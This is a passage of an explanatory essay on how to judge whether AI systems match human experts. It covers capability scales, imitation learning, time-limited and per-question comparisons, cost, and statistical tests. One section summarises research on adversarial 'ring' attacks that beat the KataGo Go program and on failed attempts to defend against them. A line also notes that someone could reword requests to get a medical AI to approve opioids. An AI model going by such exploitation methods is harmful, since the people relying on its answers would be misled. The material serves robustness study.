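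where k measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. In 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people by treating each group as if it were another model.

| Human group | Estimated capability | Some of the human scores used |
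|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers on science and general knowledge tests |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Educated people outside their field, including one computer science PhD student on a mathematics test |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, and an estimated 89.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, and 79.6% agreement between experts on a finance test |
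| Top performer | 4.53 | One player's 90% on a geography test, and one mathematics medallist's 90% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as the domain expert. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, so by this measure it had passed the single expert but not the committee.

The order of the groups is plausible, but the distances between them are not reliable. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits and tools. The committee's position is especially doubtful because neither of the figures behind it comes from a committee of experts answering questions together. The 35% is the combined score of eight teams in the FrontierMath competition, where many participants were undergraduates and the teams never agreed on a joint answer. The finance figure measures how often experts agree with one another, not how often a committee is right.

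The top performer's position is based on two people who took different tests, so it doesn't show that one outstanding individual outperforms a committee by more than a committee outperforms an ordinary expert. The Lab's extrapolation that models would reach this level around October 2027 relies on the 4.53 figure and is at least as uncertain.

The scale also assumes that a single quantity explains performance on every test. To make this roughly true, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight of the 38 tests, mostly common-sense and visual puzzles that are easy for people and used to be hard for AI systems. With those tests included, average humans were rated more capable than domain experts, because the average humans had mostly taken the puzzles, where they beat AI, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

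Later results show the same problem among the models themselves. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on Epoch's index, which uses different units from the Lab's scale. Astra leads the overall index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A high position on the index also does not guarantee good work in a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

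### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Language models learn much of what they know by predicting text that people have written, but they can outperform the people they learned from. The economist Tom Cunningham built a model to show why in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). Several of the reasons also explain why a group can do better than its members.

In Cunningham's model, each question consists of features that take the value 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight that nobody knows in advance. People see the true answers to some questions and estimate the weights from them. The computer has only the questions and answers that people write down.

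Suppose the features describe a patient, and the answer is how much a drug's level in the blood will rise. The first feature is 1 if the patient is over 75, the second if the patient has kidney disease, and the third if the patient takes a certain second drug. Let the true weights be 5, 2 and 1. Two doctors have each seen two kinds of patient:

| Patient | Rise | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 8 | Both doctors |
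| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | Doctor A |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | Doctor B |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | Neither |

Doctor A's two patients differ only in kidney disease, so she works out that its weight is 2. She also knows that the other two weights add up to 6, but not how to divide them. With no reason to favour either, she guesses 3 for each. She predicts 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 for the new patient in the last row. Doctor B similarly learns that the weight of the second drug is 1 and guesses 3.5 for each of the others, so he predicts −1.

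A computer trained on both doctors' records has all three observations, so it can solve for all three weights and give the correct answer, 2. Cunningham calls this interpolation. Averaging the doctors' predictions would give −1.5, and even the better prediction is off by 3. But if the doctors had shared their records, they could have answered this question with the same algebra as the computer.

Interpolation is one of five mechanisms that Cunningham describes, and noise is a simpler one. If people's answers vary at random around the truth, a computer that learns the average answer will be more accurate than they are. The squared error of the average answer is never larger than the mean of the people's squared errors, although it can be larger than the best person's. If the truth is 50 and two people say 52 and 70, their average is 61, which is much closer to the truth than 70 but much further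 from it than 52.

Another mechanism is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer a question about water like a hydrologist and a question about insects like an entomologist. No one person has both kinds of knowledge. This mechanism matters most for the matched-specialist reading of the criterion, because it could let one system match a different specialist on each question.

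The computer may also start with better assumptions about what patterns to expect, which Cunningham calls its priors. He cites research from the 1950s onwards in which simple linear regressions beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information. The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply but not explain. People can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

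Imitation can also make a system worse than the people it learned from. If they record only part of what they have seen, the computer has less information than they do. It also does worse if people write outside their expertise. Suppose both doctors write down guesses for every possible patient, and the computer learns the average of their estimated weights, as Cunningham conjectures it would. For the patient (1, −1, 1), Doctor A correctly says 4, because she has seen such a patient. Doctor B guesses 1, and the computer predicts 2.5. Cunningham expects this to be a problem for subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the least informed people may write the most.

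He then distinguishes four meanings of "superhuman". Each requires the computer's error to be no greater than a different measure of human error. The weakest uses the average of the individual people's errors, and the next uses the error of their average answer. The third uses the error of the person who did best over the whole set of questions. The fourth, "super-strong" version uses the best answer anyone gave to each question, much like a best-of-group score. Neither the second nor the third is always stricter, since a group's average answer may be better or worse than its best member's answers.

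According to Cunningham, noise reduction and specialization are enough for the first three versions, but the super-strong version requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The super-strong version is also stricter than the matched-specialist reading, which picks the human before anyone answers. For example, a hydrologist may be the right person to ask about a river and still get the answer wrong, while someone else happens to get it right.

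Questions that no human has answered provide a direct test of the super-strong version. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The systems had up to $300 of computation per problem to find a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. On those two, Astra did better than every mathematician who had tried them. But OpenAI also trained Astra by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, so its success does not show that imitation alone can produce answers that no human has found.

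## What counts as a question, and on what terms

Each Erdős problem is a single question with an answer that a computer can check. Much of what people want from experts is less well defined. A doctor might ask a pharmacologist whether apixaban interacts with diclofenac, but he might instead ask her to write a pain treatment plan for the patient, or put her in charge of the drugs on a ward, where nobody tells her which patients need a second look. The single-expert criterion could cover all of these, but it becomes harder to meet as the task grows from answering a question to producing a piece of work to doing a job.

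### From an answer to a job

Graders can mark an answer about two drugs right or wrong, but a treatment plan may name the right drug and the wrong dose. To grade a plan, they need a list of requirements, or they can compare it with an expert's plan without knowing who wrote which. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenAI's GDPval test, which used blind grading by professionals.

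Errors also accumulate in a longer piece of work. Suppose a plan takes 20 decisions, one mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent. A pharmacologist who gets each decision right 99% of the time writes a sound plan 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A system that gets each one right 95% of the time does so 36% of the time. A gap of four percentage points on short questions, which a small test could easily miss, becomes a gap of 46 points on the plan.

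If the system matched the pharmacologist on each of the 20 decisions, it would also match her on the plan, provided that somebody had set out the same decisions for both of them, which nobody does in a job. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The same model, inside a system Microsoft had built around it, asked early whether the patient had drunk hand sanitizer. The patient admitted it, and a blood test confirmed it. The diagnosis is easy once someone has thought to ask about hand sanitizer, so a system could match an expert on every question it receives and still do the job worse.

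Existing tests of long tasks capture only part of this. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But METR still writes the instructions and defines success in advance. Epoch AI objects that such tasks tend to be closed-ended and need no outside context, whereas real tasks come bundled with others.

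According to METR's June 2026 progress report, AI agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. They do much worse when the work calls for strategic judgement. A large task with a clear measure of success may therefore be easier for a system than a smaller one where it has to work out what counts as success.

### Experts with a time limit

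Richard Ngo sorts tasks by how long people get to do them. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. He gives examples for six values of t:

| Time | Some of the tasks on which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| One second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
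| One minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring part of a photograph |
| One hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| One day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| One month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
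| One year | Nearly everything |

Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people longer than a year, but Ngo thinks they can almost always be split into shorter ones. One reader replied that learning a profession such as surgery also takes years.

The definition requires an AI to beat most experts on most tasks. Beating most experts is stricter than matching one of them, and close to beating the median. Having to win on only most tasks is far more lenient than the single-expert criterion, since a one-hour AGI could lose to every expert on 40% of one-hour tasks. Ngo insisted on experts rather than laypeople, because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, but he doubted that the exact expert threshold would matter much. The wide spread in the 12 accountants' scores suggests that it can matter a great deal.

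Ngo extends the idea to groups with the (t, n)-AGI, which beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. By superintelligence, he usually means a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. He expected the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks of length t. If he is right, the first system to beat experts at work that takes them 100 hours would be well past the bar on questions that take them one hour.

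He chose time as the measure because he thinks staying coherent over long periods is hard for both people and neural networks. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit him with the idea behind METR's "time horizon". They timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.

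A time horizon is not quite a value of t, because it covers mainly software work and requires success only half the time, which may be well below what an expert achieves. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A system could then be a one-minute AGI in one field and a one-month AGI in another, and a single figure for "most tasks" would hide the weaknesses that the single-expert criterion is meant to reveal.

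### Answers prepared in private

Ngo measures the expert's time from when they receive the task. In the comments on Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes objected that the expert may have done most of the work by then. He wrote that the physicist Edward Witten could give snap answers to many questions in string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time, using intuitions he had built up over many years.

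Byrnes's own example was a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of working out how to think about its design, he could immediately list the good and bad effects of using a laser with a lower peak power, and some ways around the bad ones, even though that question had never come up. His answer took a second, but it depended on concepts he had built over weeks for a device unlike anything on the internet. A test of one-second answers would therefore partly measure months of earlier work. Byrnes suggested limiting the human's starting knowledge to what can already be found on several internet pages.

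Ngo replied that the example conflated two tasks. If the task is to spend a month on original lidar research, it already requires a one-month AGI under his framework. If the task is to answer the specific questions that one expert has been studying, the comparison is unfair because the test is tailored to that expert. He thought GPT-4 would know plenty about lidar in general that the expert did not. Most human knowledge is on the internet, so anyone looking for questions that only the expert could answer would have to cherry-pick them.

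Byrnes then proposed asking Witten to pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and to answer it himself. That way nobody would have to hunt for a convenient example, and finding promising areas to explore is itself an important human ability. Ngo asked whether an AI couldn't also pose a question that no human could answer in one second, such as a complicated piece of mathematics. Byrnes thought the one-second limit made this cheating, since GPT-4 couldn't answer Witten's question even if it ran for a thousand years. Ngo's whole point was to compare an AI that has any amount of time with a human who has a fixed amount.

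Byrnes has the better argument about the words "any question". The criterion requires S(q) ≥ H(q) for every question in Q, so the system fails if the expert can answer even one question that it cannot, however anyone found that question. Questions that the AI could ask and people couldn't answer don't change this, because the criterion doesn't require people to match the AI. If Q includes everything that anyone could ask, it includes the result of a measurement that the expert made yesterday and has told nobody about, which the system couldn't work out however intelligent it was.

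Ngo's reply does protect his own definition, since "most tasks" allows for exceptions. It also suggests two ways to make the criterion usable. Testers can choose Q without considering what a particular expert has been working on, or they can count the preparation as part of the task and give the system the expert's materials and as much time to study them as the expert had.

Preparation can make a large difference even in ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A system could therefore match a skilled newcomer but fall well short of an insider. METR accordingly describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

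Byrnes also predicted that language models would never be able to do a month of original lidar research. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems don't refute this, but they suggest that Witten would have to choose his question more carefully now than in 2023.

### Doctors without a search engine

After choosing the questions, testers still have to decide how long the human and the AI each get, what they may look up and how many attempts they can make. Many publish scores without reporting these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people who took the test.

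McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the time and resources participants had, how long they actually spent on a typical question, and what motivated them to do well. They worry that a badly run human test sets the baseline too low. A low baseline exaggerates a model's danger in a safety report and its skill in an advertisement.

Microsoft's diagnostic study, the source of the hand sanitizer case, shows how much such choices matter. Nori and colleagues turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings and makes up plausible ones for tests that the original article does not mention. A second model grades the diagnosis.

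Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. They got 19.9% right on average, and the best of them got 41%. Microsoft's system, in which one model simulates a panel of five doctors with different roles, reached about 80% on all 304 cases using o3. A version that runs several panels and picks the best diagnosis reached 85.5%. The difference in case sets does not explain the gap, since AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

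Both sides had the same opening information and the same source of findings, and neither had a time limit. But the doctors could not use search engines, other online sources or language models. Nori and colleagues had good reason to forbid these, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The rule also denied doctors the guidelines and reference works they consult at work, while o3 could still use whatever it had learned from medical texts in training.

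A narrower rule could have blocked the journal's cases and allowed other sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports results under a similar rule for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. The model scored 44.4% without tools and 51.4% when it could run code and search the web with certain sites blocked. Similar help might raise doctors' scores by more or less than seven points.

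All the doctors were also generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to specialists. Under the matched-specialist reading of the criterion, the system should be compared with an oncologist on a cancer case and a toxicologist on a poisoning case. Nori and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

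Search alone might not have closed the gap, since even if it had doubled the doctors' average, they would still have scored half as much as the system. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that, on rare and difficult cases, the system beats a generalist working from memory. It gives little idea of how the system compares with the right specialist with her usual resources, or with any doctor on ordinary cases, because none of the patients was healthy or had only a minor complaint.

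### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

Changing the time budget alone can change whether experts or AI agents score higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, one of which is to make a training script run faster. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

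Agents write code quickly, so a short budget suits them, while the experts gained more from each extra hour. However, the 32-hour budget was divided into separate attempts, and only the best one counted. For people, it covered four eight-hour attempts, usually by different experts, and nobody worked on a problem for the full 32 hours. The human score at 32 hours is therefore the best of a group and is weak evidence about a single expert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the AI equivalent as 16 attempts of two hours each.

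These results date from late 2024, and models have improved a lot since. METR counts an attempt at one of the seven problems as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, using METR's records, lists success rates of about 1% for o1-preview, from 2024, and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The problems are public, so Claude Opus 4.6 could have seen them in training. METR (2026) asked Anthropic about this, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

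By early 2026, a model could almost always match an average expert's full day of work on these problems. This doesn't show whether it would also beat the best of four experts. Margondai and colleagues still cite the 32-hour result as evidence that people do better on long tasks, but that result comes from models too old to support a claim about 2026.

The number of attempts matters in the same way as time. When Google DeepMind tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks, it makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any of them works. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of solving a challenge at least once in 50 attempts. This is a sensible way to measure danger, because an attacker can keep trying, but it would be a poor way to compare a system with a pharmacologist, whose patient takes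 the drug after one answer.

### Expert level at what price

The criterion does not mention cost. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it for the price of a human. The affordable kind matters for jobs and economic growth, because an employer has little reason to replace a worker with something more expensive. Some dangers require only the first kind, since a machine that costs far more than a person might still acquire resources illicitly or cause destruction. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, warned that people often imagine the two arriving together, although AI that can do the work at any cost could come years earlier.

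The Microsoft study contains an example of each. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, but it ordered so many tests that the average bill was $7,850, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. It was better than the doctors only if cost didn't matter. One version of Microsoft's system got 79.9% right for about $2,400, so it was both more accurate and cheaper. Running the model accounted for about 15 cents per case, so comparing only the price of computation with a doctor's fee would have missed nearly all of the difference.

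The same mistake can make AI look cheaper than it is. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Somebody may still have to check the agents' work. Suppose that an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the checker catches every failure and the agent tries again each time, the expected cost of a good result is

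(c + v) / p.

If c is $2.39, v is $10 and p is one half, this comes to $24.78, and the saving disappears. Margondai and colleagues similarly criticize claims that AI does professional work a hundred times more cheaply, because those claims leave out the cost of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

Google DeepMind includes these costs in one of its thresholds for dangerous capability. A model reaches the threshold by fully automating the work of any Google research team trying to improve AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Someone choosing between an AI system and a pharmacologist needs a similar condition, one that counts the time spent checking the answer as part of the system's cost.

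## Matching on average and matching on every question

Suppose a pharmacologist and an AI system answer the same questions with the same time limit and the same reference books. There are still two ways to decide whether the system did at least as well. In an average match, the system's mean score over n questions is at least the expert's:

(1/n) Σ S(q) ≥ (1/n) Σ H(q).

Taken literally, "on any specific question" means that the system must do at least as well as the expert on every question, or S(q) ≥ H(q) for each q. A system that achieves this also matches the expert on average. The reverse isn't true, because a system can make up for poor answers about kidney disease with good ones about painkillers. Nearly all published comparisons report only averages, including those on GPQA, ABC-Bench and Microsoft's diagnostic cases.

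An average match is guaranteed only for the mix of questions in the test. Someone who asks mostly about kidney disease, for example, could get worse answers from the system than from the expert. A system that does at least as well as the expert on every question will also do at least as well on average for any mix.

### One hundred questions

Suppose the pharmacologist and the system each answer 100 questions once, with these results:

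| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Expert wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The system beats the expert on average, with six more correct answers. But on nine questions, a doctor who asked the system got a wrong answer and would have got a right one from the expert, so the system seems to have failed the criterion nine times.

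Those nine questions are weaker evidence than they seem. If two pharmacologists each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, then out of 100 questions, the first will be right and the second wrong on about 16 (100 × 0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse will happen on about 16 more. Each appears to fall short of the other about 16 times, although they are equally good on every question. The criterion compares expected scores, and a single answer is not enough to determine someone's expected score.

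Two different systems could have produced the table. One has an 86% chance of answering each question correctly, while the expert has an 80% chance, so the system meets the criterion on all 100 questions. If their errors are independent, it will miss about 11 questions that she gets right, so the nine in the table are unsurprising. The other system always gets the same 86 questions right and the same 14 wrong. If the expert is just as consistent, this system falls short of her on those nine questions.

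Asking the nine questions again would help tell these systems apart. The system with an 86% chance would get about eight of them right, and the consistent one would get none. The expert would have to answer again too, because she may have been lucky on those nine the first time.

Sixteen is also the most that chance would produce for two equally able people who average 80%. Suppose both always get 60 easy questions right, and each has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. They still average 80%, but the first will be right and the second wrong on only about ten questions (40 × 0.5 × 0.5). If everyone always gets the same questions right, the number falls to zero. So nine such cases are not evidence of a per-question match either.

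It matters more whether the nine questions have something in common. Suppose the test included ten questions about patients with kidney failure, and seven of the nine were among them. A system with an 86% chance of answering each question correctly would get seven or more of those ten wrong less than once in 10,000 tests. Anyone who sorts the questions in enough ways will find a category that looks bad by luck, so this result would be a reason to test the system on new questions about kidney failure.

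### From par-human to efficient

Arbital, a wiki largely about AI safety, has a scale for how good an AI is at something compared with people. Most of its examples come from chess:

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that the people cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986 |
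| Par-human | Wins some and loses some, with different strengths | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the result | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, or wins in ways they don't understand | Go programs in 2017 |
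| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers programs in 2007 |

A system that matches the expert on average can be merely par-human. The system in the 100-question example is better than the expert on some questions and possibly worse on others. Even "superhuman" describes the results of whole games. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives chess ratings of about 3700 for the best programs and 2837 for the top human player. Under the standard formula, the human would be expected to score less than 1% of the points. A program could have that record and still misjudge a few positions that a master would understand.

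The per-question reading is closest to "efficient". If an expert reliably beat the system on some kind of question, people could improve on its results by taking her advice on those questions, so the system would not be efficient.

An efficient system can still be wrong, but people cannot systematically predict its errors. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star may be far off, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be 10% too high. Arbital compares this to share prices, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can tell whether they are too high or too low. A system can also be efficient relative to some people but not others. A casual player who thinks a modern chess program has blundered is almost certainly mistaken, whereas a grandmaster with hours to study the position might be right.

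Efficiency relative to a whole profession is stricter than a per-question match with one expert, because several experts together can improve on a system that matches each of them on every question. Suppose a system has an 86% chance of being right on every yes-or-no question, each pharmacologist has an 80% chance, and all their errors are independent. If one pharmacologist disagrees with the system, the system is more likely to be right. But two pharmacologists will both correctly disagree with it on 9.0% of questions (0.14 × 0.8 × 0.8) and both wrongly disagree on only 3.4% (0.86 × 0.2 × 0.2), so a doctor should overrule the system when both disagree with it. This would raise accuracy from 86% to about 92%.

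The steps do not always come in the same order. An AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it has strange weaknesses that people can see. Go programs turned out to have such a weakness.

### Go programs and the ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs were much stronger. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, an open-source program, later beat ELF OpenGo.

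In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

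The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. But the attacker loses to amateur Go players.

People can use the trick as well. One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone head start against KataGo and won 2–1. Most observers had expected him to lose even with that advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.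 The two men faced different versions of KataGo, but the contrast shows that its strength in ordinary games did little to protect it against someone who knew about the rings.

If each board position is a question about what to play next, KataGo is far above the per-question bar on nearly all positions in normal games. It falls below the bar on some positions with rings, which many amateurs would handle correctly. These positions are so rare in normal play that, as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited them in the three years since KataGo's release. But an opponent who knows about them can make one appear in every game. KataGo was superhuman on average over a mix of positions that such an opponent can change.

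The title of a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, expresses the strict view that a program does not count as superhuman if strong human players can beat it. The discussion there considered whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many flaws that there would always be another to exploit.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Some flaws are easy to fix. An earlier attacker from Wang's team got KataGo to pass its turn, which ended the game too soon. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

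The rings have been much harder to deal with. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the new KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

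- **More practice on such positions.** They attacked a May 2024 version of KataGo with over twice as much of this practice. A new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat the attackers it had already met. The last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at the same setting.
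- **A different kind of neural network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

Tseng's team also found a weakness unrelated to rings, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The defences still helped, because they generally made a successful attack harder to find. One new attacker won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

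Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, had more success by mixing the two kinds of network. In 720 games against the existing attacker, played from 24 openings that contained rings, the mixed network lost about 24% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. It also correctly recognized 80% of ladders, up from 59%. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early and that strong Go programs can misread. But Wu's team did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and new attackers defeated the other defences.

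A KataGo developer explained why the problem persists in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng's team. Rings vary in size, in the stones inside them and in how many empty points surround each group, so the number of possible situations is enormous. KataGo learns by playing itself, and rings rarely appear in those games. What it learns about other fights does not carry over well enough to rings, which leaves many separate flaws for an attacker to find.

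These results favour the view that KataGo has many flaws, though far more training might still remove them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists ladders and the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of superhuman programs. In August 2026, KataGo's main training run switched to transformers, which are stronger than its earlier networks. But the experiment by Tseng's team gives little reason to expect the switch alone to protect KataGo from such attacks.

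### Weighting errors by harm

Unlike losing a game of Go, a wrong answer about drugs can kill someone. In the 100-question example, the system got nine questions wrong that the expert got right, and the expert got 15 wrong that the system got right. If the system's nine errors are on average more than about 1.7 times (15/9) as harmful as the expert's 15, the expert is the safer choice, even though she gets six more questions wrong.

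Let f(q) be how often a question comes up and h(q) the harm that a wrong answer does. The system's expected harm is then

Σ f(q) × h(q) × (1 − S(q)),

and the expert's is the same with H(q) in place of S(q). If S(q) ≥ H(q) for every question, the system does no more expected harm than the expert, whatever the values of f and h. This is a practical advantage of a per-question match, because nobody has to agree on how bad each error is. With an average match, the weights can reverse the result.

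The formula assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally harmful. But if the correct grade for a drug interaction is "major", "minor" is a worse mistake than "moderate". Suppose answering "minor" causes ten units of harm and answering "moderate" causes two. A system that answers correctly 90% of the time and otherwise says "minor" causes one unit of expected harm, while a pharmacologist who is correct 85% of the time and otherwise says "moderate" causes 0.3. When wrong answers differ this much, testers should compare the expected harm on each question, not just the chance of being right.

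Harm weights can also reward a useless system. Suppose ten of 100 drug pairs are dangerous, and a pharmacologist classifies 80% of both the dangerous and the safe pairs correctly. She misses two dangerous pairs and raises 18 false alarms. A program that labels every pair dangerous misses none and raises 90 false alarms. If a missed danger is weighted more than 36 times as heavily as a false alarm, the program scores better than she does, although its answer never depends on the drugs. The weight for false alarms therefore has to account for the harm to patients who go without a useful painkiller and for doctors learning to ignore warnings.

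### Mistakes that no expert would make

KataGo fails the criterion if we read it literally, because amateurs handle some positions better. Tseng and colleagues use a similar standard. They call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. None of the programs they defended against such attacks met this standard.

Whether such a failure should disqualify a system depends partly on who chooses the questions. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games would lose a great deal by rejecting it over positions that almost never arise. But someone betting on KataGo against an opponent who knows about the rings should worry mainly about those positions. Most patients aren't trying to trick a medical system, but a person seeking opioids could reword a request until the system approved it, and then share the wording.

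A weakness in an AI system is worse than one in a person because every copy of the system has it, whereas a pharmacologist's colleagues may not share her blind spot. Different systems can also have the same weakness. People have used the ring trick to beat ELF OpenGo and several other Go programs.

Experts also make mistakes that no program would, such as misreading a dose at the end of a night shift, and hospitals still employ them. A mistake that looks absurd to people may also be easier to catch than a subtle one. A novice watching KataGo could learn to spot a threatened ring of stones, but someone who relied on KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning would get no warning until it was too late.

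Under a sensible rule, a system would fail if an expert reliably does better on a kind of question that people can describe in advance, and if wrong answers to such questions do serious harm. One strange error would not be enough, since it might be bad luck. Until developers fix such a weakness, users can send those questions to an expert, as long as they can recognize them and nobody is disguising them.

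## How a match with an expert is tested

Testers see only a limited number of answers, so a system that scores slightly below the expert may be worse or may have scored lower by chance. They need a rule for deciding when the scores are close enough to count as a match.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

A common rule is to declare a match if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the scores. Suppose a pharmacologist gets 40 out of 50 questions right, and a system gets 33 right out of 50 different but similar questions. The gap is 14 percentage points, but two equally good respondents would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. A difference is conventionally significant only if that probability is below 5%, so the system matches the pharmacologist under this rule.

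With 500 questions each, the same gap would be overwhelming evidence that the system is worse. A non-significant result can mean that the system and the expert are equally good or that the test was too small to tell them apart. A developer who wanted to announce a match could therefore ask fewer questions.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

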